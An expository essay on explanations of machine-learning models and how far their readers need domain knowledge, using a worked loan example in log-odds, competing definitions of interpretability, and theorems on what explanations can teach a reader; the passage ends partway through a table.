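# The role of domain knowledge in interpreting machine-learning model explanations

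## Model explanations and the knowledge their readers bring

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to past data, that turns inputs into a prediction. Banks use models to estimate whether a borrower will default on a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate whether a patient will get worse. Each input, such as an applicant's income, a patient's blood pressure or one pixel of a scan, is called a feature. Large models combine so many numbers that nobody can follow the calculation by reading it, so developers often give people information about why the model makes its predictions, called an explanation.

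Readers of these explanations differ widely in what they know. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a scan on which colour marks the regions that counted towards a finding of cancer, which a doctor can understand but a patient may not. How much a person must know about medicine, credit or physics to read an explanation correctly is disputed. The meaning of interpretability, the general word for how far people can understand a model, is also disputed. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines it without reference to knowledge of the subject.

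### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the usual method, which compares the prediction with a baseline, such as the prediction for an average case, and divides the difference among the features. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, uses a rule from game theory to divide it. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. In practice, the software approximates this average because the number of orders is enormous. LIME, another popular method, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple formula to the results. Different methods can give very different answers. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank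 correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the features.

For images, the attribution is usually a heat map. Software calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the picture accordingly. The raw maps tend to be speckled. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a variant called SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the same image.

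Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have altered the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have made an offer at £45,000. A program finds these explanations by searching for the inputs closest to the original that lead to the other outcome. There are usually several, and the smallest change is not always the most useful, because it may involve something the person can't alter, such as their age.

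Concept-based explanations are expressed in ideas that people already use, instead of pixels. TCAV, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists among the established methods, starts with images that a person has chosen to illustrate a concept, such as an irregular tumour border, and others that lack it. It finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates the two sets, then measures whether a step in that direction raises the score for the diagnosis. A concept bottleneck model is built to predict named concepts from the image and compute the diagnosis from them.

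An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because its developers restrict its form before training to something people can read, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted features. Even so, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, report from their own projects that a plain regression can be impossible to understand if its features mean nothing to the reader.

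Attributions, heat maps, TCAV and most counterfactuals are post-hoc explanations. A separate method produces them after the model is trained, and they may misdescribe it. An explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it describes the model) differs from its plausibility (how convincing it seems to a reader).

### A loan application in log-odds

Suppose a bank estimates the probability that an applicant will default from two features, the debt ratio (the share of monthly income spent on repaying debts) and the number of years the applicant has lived at their current address. The bank uses logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability with a fixed formula. The figures in this example are invented.

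The sum is in units called log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero therefore means an even chance, and negative values mean that the event is less likely than not. To get back from log-odds *z* to a probability *p*, one raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power *z*, which gives the odds, and divides the odds by one plus the odds:

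*p* = *e*^*z* / (1 + *e*^*z*)

The model's baseline is its output for an applicant with average values on both features, which is log-odds of −1.0. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) sets out a standard form of attribution for a weighted sum like this one, in which a feature's contribution is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average. If the weight on the debt ratio is 3, the average ratio is 0.3 and this applicant's is 0.6, the debt ratio contributes 3 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.9. If the weight on years at the address is −0.1, the average is three years and this applicant has stayed for seven, the address contributes −0.1 × (7 − 3) = −0.4.

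| Step | Log-odds | Odds | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.0 | 0.37 | 27% |
| Debt ratio adds 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 48% |
| Years at address subtract 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 38% |

The contributions add up in log-odds but not in percentages. In the table, the debt ratio raises the probability by about 21 points. If the address is added first, the probability drops to 20% and the debt ratio then raises it to 38%, a rise of 18 points from the same 0.9 in log-odds. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) argues that a credit model's attributions can differ for the log-odds, the probability and the accept-or-refuse decision, so the analyst should pick the one that matches the model's use.

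Even people who build models for a living find it hard to work out from a logistic model's weights how its output will change. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) imagine two people, Alice at a 10% risk and Bob at 25%, who both learn that one more unit of a feature multiplies their odds by five. Alice's risk rises to about 36% and Bob's to about 62%, so only Bob crosses a 50% threshold. Dervovic and colleagues then gave small logistic models to AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan and analysed the answers of 36 of them. When asked how much the output would change if one input changed, participants most often chose "don't know", and wrong answers outnumbered right ones. They did much better with a version of the same models that worked directly in probabilities (the 95% interval for the gap was 23 to 50 percentage points). Participants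 weren't told what type of model the weights came from, so the study probably understates what a forewarned expert with a calculator could do, but it is still good evidence that readers need more than a list of weights to understand a model.

### Three questions about one prediction

When the applicant, the loan officer and an auditor look at the table above, one might want to know what the model did, another whether it is right about the applicant, and the third what the lender should do.

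The model started at −1.0, added 0.9 for the debt ratio, subtracted 0.4 for the address and arrived at 38%. To follow this, a reader needs to know what log-odds are, what the baseline stands for and how the method assigns contributions, but needs almost no knowledge of lending. Counterfactuals require just as little. If the bank refuses anyone above 30%, this applicant would have passed with a debt ratio of 0.48, or with eleven years at the same address, and anyone with the formula can check both. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual describes only what a decision-maker's belief depends on, and that the belief "need not reflect reality"; their example is someone who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn.

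Whether the model is right about the applicant depends on facts outside the formula. Suppose the applicant shares a mortgage equally with a sister, and the credit bureau lists the full repayment under both names. If only the applicant's half is counted, the debt ratio might be 0.4. Its contribution then falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the total falls to −1.1 and the probability falls to 25%, under the bank's limit. The original explanation accurately described what the model did with a misleading number. To catch the problem, a reader has to know how credit files treat joint debts. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, treats every feature as a measurement with choices built into it and advises developers to consult people who know about measurement in the relevant field.

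A single repaid loan does not refute a 38% estimate of default risk. To test the estimate, the lender has to look at many applicants with similar scores and see whether roughly 38 in 100 default. Even if they do, paying off debts would not necessarily make this applicant less likely to default. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations, and that reading these as causes requires assumptions that authors seldom state.

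Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, make the same distinction for scientists between auditing a model and using it to learn about the world, and say the two goals "must not be conflated". An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or rules, but a scientist who wants to learn from it has to trust it, preferably after several rounds of audit.

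The choice of Shapley calculation can change a feature's contribution. Chen and colleagues used health-survey data on 25,535 people to fit a model that predicts death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. One version of the calculation gave body mass index a contribution of zero, which correctly describes the model. Another gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues defend the first version for someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan, and the second for a biologist looking for genes worth testing. A reader who doesn't know which version produced a chart can't tell whether a feature's contribution means that the model used that feature or only that the feature is correlated with others it used.

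Even a reader who understands the model completely and agrees with its estimate still has to consider costs, law and fairness to decide what the lender should do. If a repaid loan earns the bank £3,000 and a default loses it £7,000, lending breaks even at a default probability of 30%, which is where the bank in the example drew its limit. At 38%, it would expect to lose about £800. But the bank could ask for documents, offer a smaller sum or accept a guarantor, and a regulator might object to any use of address history.

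### Domain knowledge and machine-learning knowledge

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject a model is about, including how people produced and recorded the model's data. Some of it is theory, such as an economist's account of why heavy repayments leave a household exposed when its income drops. Some is practical know-how, like an experienced loan officer's sense that a debt ratio looks too high for the payslips in the file. Some comes from personal experience. A loan applicant often knows more than anyone else about her own circumstances, such as why she moved house and who pays the mortgage.

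Readers can know a field's theory well without knowing how its data were recorded. In hospitals, for example, the time of day at which staff order a laboratory test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does, according to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. Nurses collect routine samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round, and a test at an odd hour can mean that someone was worried about the patient. Researchers once attributed a daily swing in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to staff sampling sicker patients more often. Knowledge of physiology alone would not have revealed this. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that a missing result can also be informative, since doctors often order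 tests because they suspect a problem.

The division into theory, know-how and experience follows Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, who object to the habit of placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. They distinguish formal knowledge (codified theory of the textbook kind), instrumental knowledge (the ability to apply it, usually with tools) and personal knowledge (lived experience and values). Each can concern any of three contexts: machine learning, the data domain, or what they call the milieu, the physical and social surroundings in which people use the model. Applied to the loan, the scheme looks like this:

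| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of logistic regression | Running an attribution tool and choosing a baseline | A developer's feel for which settings work |
| Data domain | Theory of credit risk | Checking a credit file against payslips | Having lived with debt |
| Milieu | The history of redlining | Familiarity with online loan applications | Knowing why one's neighbours keep moving |

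Suresh and colleagues regard an explanation of a lending model as incomplete if it leaves out how policies such as redlining, the American practice of denying mortgages to whole neighbourhoods largely because of their residents' race, shaped the data. This is a demanding standard. A reader who only wants to know what the model did doesn't need that history, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether it is fair to count an applicant's years at an address. Suresh and colleagues also classified 58 papers on interpretability by the knowledge of the people discussed in them. Practical machine-learning skill came up in 23 papers, and formal knowledge of the social setting came up in four.

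Machine-learning knowledge, or knowledge of how models and explanation methods work, is distinct from domain knowledge, though not everyone draws the boundary in the same place. *See What I Mean?* (2025), which models how people come to understand explanations, counts familiarity with the algorithm as domain knowledge. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, divide knowledge more finely, adding data analysis as a category separate from both; an understanding of log-odds would arguably belong there. These distinctions matter when interpreting evidence. The practitioners at JPMorgan were experts in modelling and had difficulty with a scale of measurement, so their answers don't show whether a loan officer would have spotted the double-counted mortgage.

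Gilpin and colleagues attribute technical knowledge to engineers and subject knowledge to practitioners such as doctors. They acknowledge that the people affected by a decision may have neither, only a basic understanding of how the world works. In the loan case, this understates what the applicant knows. She may never have heard of log-odds, but she may be the only person involved who knows that her sister pays half the mortgage.

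## Competing definitions of interpretability

Researchers have never agreed on what "interpretable" means, so whether a bank's model is interpretable to a loan applicant depends on the definition used. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the term. A House of Lords review of AI in Britain later noted that expert witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" in varying ways, sometimes interchangeably. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) cites the review and adds that even the common definition it adopts is disputed. Most of the definitions in *XAI Handbook* (2021) treat explaining and interpreting as much the same thing.

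### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton addresses the competing definitions of interpretability by separating transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc explanations. He then divides transparency further.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human capacities are so limited that the vagueness spans only a few orders of magnitude. No type of model is automatically simulatable, since a linear model with thousands of terms can be harder to work through than a small neural network.

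Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure above 150. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features do not meet this definition. Lipton warns against trusting intuitive explanations too much. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

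Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, training provably converges to a single solution, even on previously unseen data. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

A reader needs no knowledge of the subject to simulate a model, and a mathematician can judge a training procedure without knowing what the data are about. Decomposability, however, requires inputs to be meaningful to someone, and Lipton doesn't specify who that is.

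### Definitions that refer to a reader

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) adapt a dictionary entry to define interpretability as the ability to explain a model or present it "in understandable terms to a human". The definition doesn't specify how much that person knows, so it could apply to a radiologist or her patient. They suggest that expertise affects a reader's "cognitive chunks", the units into which people group information. A clinician, for instance, may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions. They also suggest that experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. They offer these ideas as hypotheses, without evidence of their own.

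Proposed tests of interpretability differ greatly in how much they depend on domain knowledge. Researchers can ask doctors to diagnose patients with the model's help, or give lay people a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation. They can also use a proxy that requires no human participants, such as the number of terms in the model's formula. A ten-term formula would score well on that measure even if no doctor could use it.

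In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, Miller (2017) adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". He treats explainability as a synonym and distinguishes both from justification, which explains why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it.

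How much domain knowledge an observer needs depends on how far back they trace the cause of a decision. The cause of the bank's 38% estimate could be the 0.9 that the debt ratio added, which anyone can check, or whatever made the applicant's debts so large. *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) cites Miller's definition and concludes that understanding a decision's cause takes domain knowledge, but this follows only if the cause lies outside the model.

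Background knowledge also matters because of the way people ask for explanations. Miller argues that they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another they expected. In his example, a program that classifies pictures of arthropods can explain why it chose "beetle" over "spider" by citing the six legs, without mentioning eyes or wings. This explanation will satisfy only someone who knows that spiders have eight legs.

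In their preprint *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) focus on understanding the subject matter. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models for the "extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". Knowledge is relevant if it provides "insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". They note that in genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, though the interpretations should be consistent. They also set two standards of accuracy. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, is how well the interpretation captures what the model learned.

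The wording of the definition changed on publication. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, quote a journal version that covers relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". A false pattern that a model has learned clearly falls under the later wording, but arguably not under the earlier one.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, bring domain knowledge into the construction of the model. In their definition, an interpretable model "obeys a domain-specific set of constraints" that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. During training, a program looks for the model *f* that minimises

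(1/*n*) Σ Loss(*f*, *z*ᵢ) + *C* × InterpretabilityPenalty(*f*)

and also meets any fixed constraints. The first term is the average error over the *n* training examples *z*ᵢ, and the number *C* sets how much error the developer will accept in return for a more readable model. The penalty might grow with the number of features. A fixed constraint might stop the predicted risk from falling as blood pressure rises, or make the model respect a law of physics.

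The right constraints on a model differ between fields. Limiting a model to a few features usually makes it easier to understand when the data is a table of patient records, but limiting a photo classifier to a few pixels would not. Rudin and colleagues say that settling on a definition of interpretability can take several rounds with domain experts. Under this approach, the developer and those experts supply much of the domain knowledge, so the eventual reader of a well-designed model might need less of it.

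### Authors who separate interpretability from explainability

*Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes transparency, interpretability and explainability. A method is transparent if its designer can describe and motivate how it sets its parameters and produces its outputs. A neural network is partly transparent by this standard because one can write down its formula, but developers often choose details such as the number of layers by rule of thumb. Interpretability means presenting some of the model's properties in terms a person can understand, for example with a heat map. Explainability also requires domain context and a goal for the analysis, so it "usually cannot be achieved purely algorithmically". Roscher and colleagues point out that someone who asks why a model made a decision needs a different explanation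 from someone who asks why it treated two similar cases differently. A list of influential features doesn't show which explanation the reader needs.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler distinguish more sharply between the two terms. They call a model interpretable if someone can understand or approximate how it gets from inputs to outputs, which depends on the model's structure and requires no domain knowledge. They argue that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1, because the form of the equation stays the same. They call a model explainable if someone can map that understanding onto what scientists in the field already know. Formulas for the density of dark matter halos, the clumps of invisible matter in which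 galaxies sit, are among their examples of models that are interpretable but not explainable. Cosmologists know what each parameter does to the curve, but they can't explain why it has that shape.

Gambhir and colleagues hold that a model can't be explainable unless it is at least partly interpretable. A physicist who wants to say that a number inside a neural network represents a particle's mass must first find that number and work out how it affects the output.

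Gambhir and colleagues discuss two apparent exceptions to the rule. Some calculations in the theory of the strong nuclear force involve nearly impossible integrals, but physicists can still see how the result depends on the strength of the force. Nobody can follow the internals of a network that imitates a slow simulation, but physicists can feed it noisy or extreme inputs and compare its responses with known physics. Gambhir and colleagues count both as partial interpretation, which preserves the rule but weakens it. If observing outputs is enough, anyone who can run a model can interpret it a little, and the rule excludes almost nothing.

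The claim that interpretability needs no domain knowledge is open to doubt. Gambhir and colleagues say that Newton's law of gravitation is easy to work with partly because people can interpret its constant as the strength of gravity. People need some knowledge of physics to interpret it that way.

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses the two words almost the other way round. Its abstract, reproduced by AI Standards Hub, defines explanation as an accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output. Interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to its users' goals, values and preferences. In the loan example, the table of log-odds explains the estimate. A loan officer interprets it by recognising that 38% is over the bank's limit and that the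 loan would probably lose money. This takes knowledge of the lending business, but she uses that knowledge to decide what to do, not to test the estimate.

According to a summary by FinRegLab, which researches technology in finance, Broniatowski considers explainability more useful to developers and interpretability important to users and regulators. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) later set out to measure the two separately with psychological tests.

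Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, distinguish explainable models from explained ones. A model is explainable if a domain expert understands its content and knows how to apply it to new cases. It is explained only once the expert also accepts it, based both on its accuracy and on theory or reasoning from outside the dataset. They call an explanation that uses terms foreign to the expert's field, such as "hidden layers", a quasi-explanation.

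| Definition | What someone has to understand | Who | Is domain knowledge part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton, simulatability | Every calculation, in reasonable time | Any person | No |
| Lipton, decomposability | The meaning of each input, parameter and step | Unspecified | In effect, since inputs need a meaning |
| Lipton, algorithmic transparency | How training behaves | Unspecified | No |
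| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The model, in understandable terms | "A human" | No, though they expect it to matter |
| Miller | The cause of a decision | An observer | Unstated |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Relationships in the data or the model | A particular audience | Yes, through the domain problem |
| Rudin and colleagues | The model, its predictions or the data | People in general | Yes, in the constraints |
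| Roscher and colleagues, explainability | The output or data, in view of a goal | The user, often a scientist | Yes |
| Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability | The model's structure | Its designer or user | No |
| Gambhir and colleagues, explainability | How the structure matches known science | Scientists | Yes |
| Broniatowski, explainability | The mechanism behind an output | Mainly developers | No |
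| Broniatowski, interpretability | What an output means for a purpose | Users and regulators | Yes, knowledge of the use and its aims |
| Kovalerchuk and colleagues, explained model | Why the model should work | A domain expert | Yes |

### Three test cases

Three invented models show where the definitions part ways. None of the authors judged these models, so the verdicts are inferences from their wording.

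Suppose a linear model multiplies ten inputs, labeled V1 to V10, by ten weights and adds up the results, but the key to the labels is missing. Anyone with a calculator can work out a prediction in a minute or two, so the model is simulatable. It therefore meets Gambhir and colleagues' definition of interpretable and Broniatowski's definition of explainable. But it isn't decomposable, and a doctor learns nothing about a patient from "V3 added 0.7". If someone finds the key and V3 turns out to be a kidney test, the model becomes decomposable even though its numbers haven't changed, so decomposability depends partly on documentation.

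The key wouldn't satisfy Kovalerchuk and colleagues, who argue that a weighted sum of unlike quantities, such as blood pressure and temperature, means nothing in medicine, and that its weights don't show which feature matters most. Say a model gives length a weight of 0.5 per decimetre and mass a weight of 1 per kilogram, so that mass looks twice as important as length. If length is measured in metres instead, its weight becomes 5 and it looks five times as important as mass, yet every prediction is the same. This is a good reason to distrust raw weights, but it doesn't affect contributions like those in the loan example, which are the same in any unit. The broader claim that such sums are meaningless seems too strong. As Rudin and colleagues note, medicine commonly uses scoring systems, which add up points for different findings and are short enough to memorise.

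A decision tree with a thousand nodes, each with a clear medical label, is decomposable, but its simulatability depends on whether one considers the whole tree or a single prediction. A balanced tree with 1,023 nodes sorts patients into 512 groups using only nine questions per patient. A doctor can follow nine questions but can't keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton suggested that simulatability might have two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of a single calculation. Some paths in a lopsided tree would be much longer, and Kovalerchuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily make sense of a branch with 50 conditions.

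Domain knowledge can make a long decision path easier to remember. If a path includes a fever, a racing pulse and low blood pressure, a doctor may remember them as one chunk, possible sepsis, while a lay reader has to remember three separate facts. The reader's domain knowledge can therefore affect simulatability, even though the definition of simulatability doesn't require any.

The last case is a short, true rule that contradicts what doctors expect. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Suppose a model fitted to hospital records of the time had produced the rule that ulcers are less likely to return in patients who have taken certain antibiotics. The rule would have been right, because a bacterium causes many ulcers. A doctor could have read it, applied it and predicted its output for any patient without believing it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues would class it as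 explainable but not explained.

Gambhir and colleagues discuss a similar case in physics, in which software searching gravitational data for a formula returns Newton's law plus an extra term that shrinks with the cube of the distance. General relativity adds a term of that form, but a physicist of Newton's era could attribute it to the software's preference for certain formulas, trust the model less, or conclude that the theory of gravity was incomplete.

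The ulcer rule shows a risk in Rudin and colleagues' approach. Specialists choosing the features in 1980 would probably have left out antibiotics, which would have made the model easier to accept but less informative. The rule does better under Murdoch and colleagues' definition, because a surprising result can give an audience more insight than one that confirms what they already believe.

| Definition | Ten columns, V1 to V10 | Thousand-node tree | Ulcer rule in 1980 |
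|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes | For one patient, not as a whole | Yes |
| Decomposability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Murdoch and colleagues, relevancy | Not to a doctor | For one patient | Yes |
| Rudin and colleagues | Doubtful, as the features mean nothing | Doubtful, as it is so large | Yes, unless the constraints exclude it |
| Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability | Yes | In part | Yes |
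| Gambhir and colleagues, explainability | No | In part | Not yet |
| Broniatowski, interpretability | In part, if the output has a clear use | For one patient | Yes |
| Kovalerchuk and colleagues, explained model | No | Only if experts accept its branches | No |

### Objections to including domain knowledge

If explainability means a mapping onto domain knowledge, then it requires domain knowledge by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Nor could a hospital use the definition to find out whether its nurses are able to use a heat map. Roscher and colleagues' remark about algorithms is partly true by definition in the same way. Their point about goals adds something, because somebody has to decide which comparison would answer the question. But that person needs to know what the analysis is for, which may take much less than a knowledge of the science. Definitions that leave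 domain knowledge out are also stipulations. Gambhir and colleagues chose to use the word "interpretability" in a sense that requires no physics, rather than discovering that it requires none.

Some domains have little theory to map onto. Kovalerchuk and colleagues give the example of predicting a new film's ratings and leave the problem open. Under their definition, a film model might never count as explained, however simple and accurate it was, because there is hardly any theory for an expert to appeal to. They also ask about fields where experts hold very different opinions. One specialist might accept a model that another rejects, and the definition includes no rule for whose judgment counts.

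Broadening the idea of domain knowledge to include facts about how the data arose answers part of this objection. Someone who runs a film website may have no theory of taste but know that devoted fans post their ratings first, or that a studio once paid for reviews. Such facts can show that a pattern is misleading, even if they can't show why people enjoy a film. Disagreement between experts is harder to deal with. One could say that a model is explained *to* a particular expert, but that would rule out any general verdict on the model.

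Expert opinion also changes over time. Doctors now accept that antibiotics can cure ulcers, so the same rule from 1980 would count as explained today. Gambhir and colleagues would probably accept this, since they regard scientific knowledge as relational, meaningful only in the context of other knowledge. It would be a problem for a regulator who wants to certify a model only once.

Definitions that refer only to the reader have a different weakness, because they don't require an explanation to be true. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, accepts that experts and lay people need different explanations, but warns that if the person asking can decide freely whether an answer is adequate, the idea becomes trivial. He argues that an explanation must be both graspable and grounded in fact, and that these demands conflict because making an explanation graspable usually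 requires leaving things out or simplifying them. Doshi-Velez and Kim's phrase "understandable terms" covers only the first demand, so taken literally it would allow an explanation that is clear, convincing and false. Murdoch and colleagues avoid this by requiring descriptive accuracy as well as relevance.

### Which disagreements are about words

Much of the dispute is about labels. Gambhir and colleagues would call the model with columns V1 to V10 interpretable but not explainable, while Broniatowski would call it explainable and, at best, partly interpretable. They could still agree on every fact about the model and about what a doctor can do with it. Erasmus and co-authors use the words differently again, as Beisbart and Räz report. In their scheme, neural networks are already explainable, and interpretation makes an existing explanation easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz consider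 this distinction "rather stipulative", prefer to treat the two words as synonyms, and conclude that the words aren't what matters.

Other apparent disagreements arise because authors are trying to understand different things. Räz distinguishes understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model, where the aim is to learn about the data or the world. Simulatability concerns the first kind, while Murdoch and colleagues' original definition concerns the second, so it isn't surprising that domain knowledge is central to their definition. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton asks whether a linear model is interpretable and gets a different answer for each sense of the word. The model is simple, and a post-hoc method might produce verbal explanations for it, but it doesn't show what it depends on in the world. Lipton adds that the answers are nearly the opposite for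 a human decision-maker.

One response to these competing definitions is to stop using the word "interpretability". Beisbart and Räz attribute a version of this view to the philosopher Krishnan, who argues that people should directly pursue the goals behind interpretability, such as detecting bias. Beisbart and Räz think this is too hasty, because interpretability, like money, may be useful for many purposes at once. Still, replacing the word with a specific task is a good way to find out whether people actually disagree. People would agree that someone with no medical training can calculate the output of the ten-term model, but they can reasonably disagree about whether that person could tell which of its patterns would hold in another hospital. They can also disagree about whether constraints chosen by experts exclude more errors than discoveries, and evidence could settle both questions.

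Kovalerchuk and colleagues report a definition of comprehensibility from Muggleton and co-authors. The comprehensibility of a rule or program, for a given population, is the average accuracy with which people from that population can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. Researchers could test whether domain knowledge matters by comparing the accuracy of doctors and lay people. But the test measures only whether people can apply a rule, so a doctor in 1980 could have scored perfectly on the ulcer rule while believing it was wrong.

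## What an explanation can tell a reader who knows nothing about the task

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) offers a proof about what a reader can learn if she can follow any explanation of a model but knows nothing about its subject. An explanation can improve her understanding of the model. But once she has seen the prediction, an explanation computed from the model alone can't help her judge whether the prediction is right.

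### The truth, the model and the reader

The proof starts from two functions. The function *f* gives the true label for any input *X*, such as whether a borrower will default. The model, *g*, gives a prediction for the same input. The model's error, *z*, compares them:

*z*(*X*) = 1 if *f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*), and 0 if they are equal

A reader has her own idea of each function, which may be wrong. Researchers can measure it by asking her to guess the true label (*f*), the model's prediction (*g*), or whether the model has made a mistake (*z*). Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tested people's understanding of models with explanations, and every quantitative measure concerned one of these three. Someone who understands *g* knows what the model does, while *f* and *z* concern whether it is right about the world. The framework doesn't cover what anyone should do about a prediction.

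Software computes the explanation, *E*, from *g* alone. LIME, SHAP, gradient heat maps and counterfactuals all work this way, since none of them uses the true label of the case.

The last element, *H*, stands for the reader's intuitions about the task. These might include knowing where the prostate is on a scan, being able to tell praise from complaint in a review, or believing that older defendants are less likely to reoffend. General abilities, such as telling colours apart, don't count. Chen, Feng and colleagues note that these intuitions may be false.

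They also distinguish between emulation tasks and discovery tasks. In an emulation task, such as naming the object in a photo, the model imitates people, whose labels define the right answer. In a discovery task, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people don't know the answer. Most real tasks lie between these extremes. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had earlier drawn a similar contrast between object recognition, where human performance can serve as the upper limit, and bail decisions, where a model may find patterns that people have missed.

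In an emulation task, the reader already knows the answer, so she can check the prediction against it without an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, an explanation may help a developer find the cause. It is harder to say what explanations add in discovery tasks.

### Two theorems and an alien

According to the first theorem, an explanation computed from the model can help readers who can't see the model's prediction make better guesses about it. Without the explanation, a reader's guess depends only on the input and her own intuitions, so nothing connects it to this particular model. The explanation provides a connection because it and the prediction both depend on *g*. The theorem describes what is possible for someone who reasons well, and doesn't guarantee that real readers will benefit.

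*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers make the models' behaviour easier to predict. To test whether any plausible explanation would do as well, the researchers substituted explanations written by models from other families that had given the same answer. The substitutes helped less with prediction, even when they came from stronger models.

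The second theorem is that once readers have seen the prediction, an explanation computed only from *g* can't further improve their understanding of the true label or of the model's error. This is trivial in an emulation task, because the readers already know the answer. In a discovery task, the explanation is statistically independent of the true label given the input and the model, because the software computes it from the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues also assume that the prediction is the best the model can offer for that input, so the explanation can't lead to a better one. A reader without intuitions therefore does best to accept the prediction.

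It follows that "complementary performance" is impossible in discovery tasks without some assumption about the reader's intuitions. Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either would alone.

Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate the argument with an alien who has to sort texts by topic but doesn't understand human language. An explanation highlights the word "basketball", and the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category. The alien can now predict the model's output for other texts that contain it, but has learned nothing about what makes a text belong under sports. If the model puts a business story about a basketball team's bankruptcy under sports, someone who reads English could look at the highlighted word and suspect a mistake, but the alien has no reason to treat the story differently from a match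 report.

Whether a task is emulation or discovery depends partly on the reader. Sorting texts by topic is an emulation task for people, but a discovery task for an alien who knows nothing about it.

### What it takes to beat the model

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers to 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. A reader sees each answer with an explanation and can accept or reject the answer. Since there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one produces the right one.

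| Reader | Wrong answers rejected (of 200) | Right answers rejected (of 800) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Rejects one answer in ten at random | 20 | 80 | 74% |
| Catches half the errors, rejects 5% of right answers | 100 | 40 | 86% |
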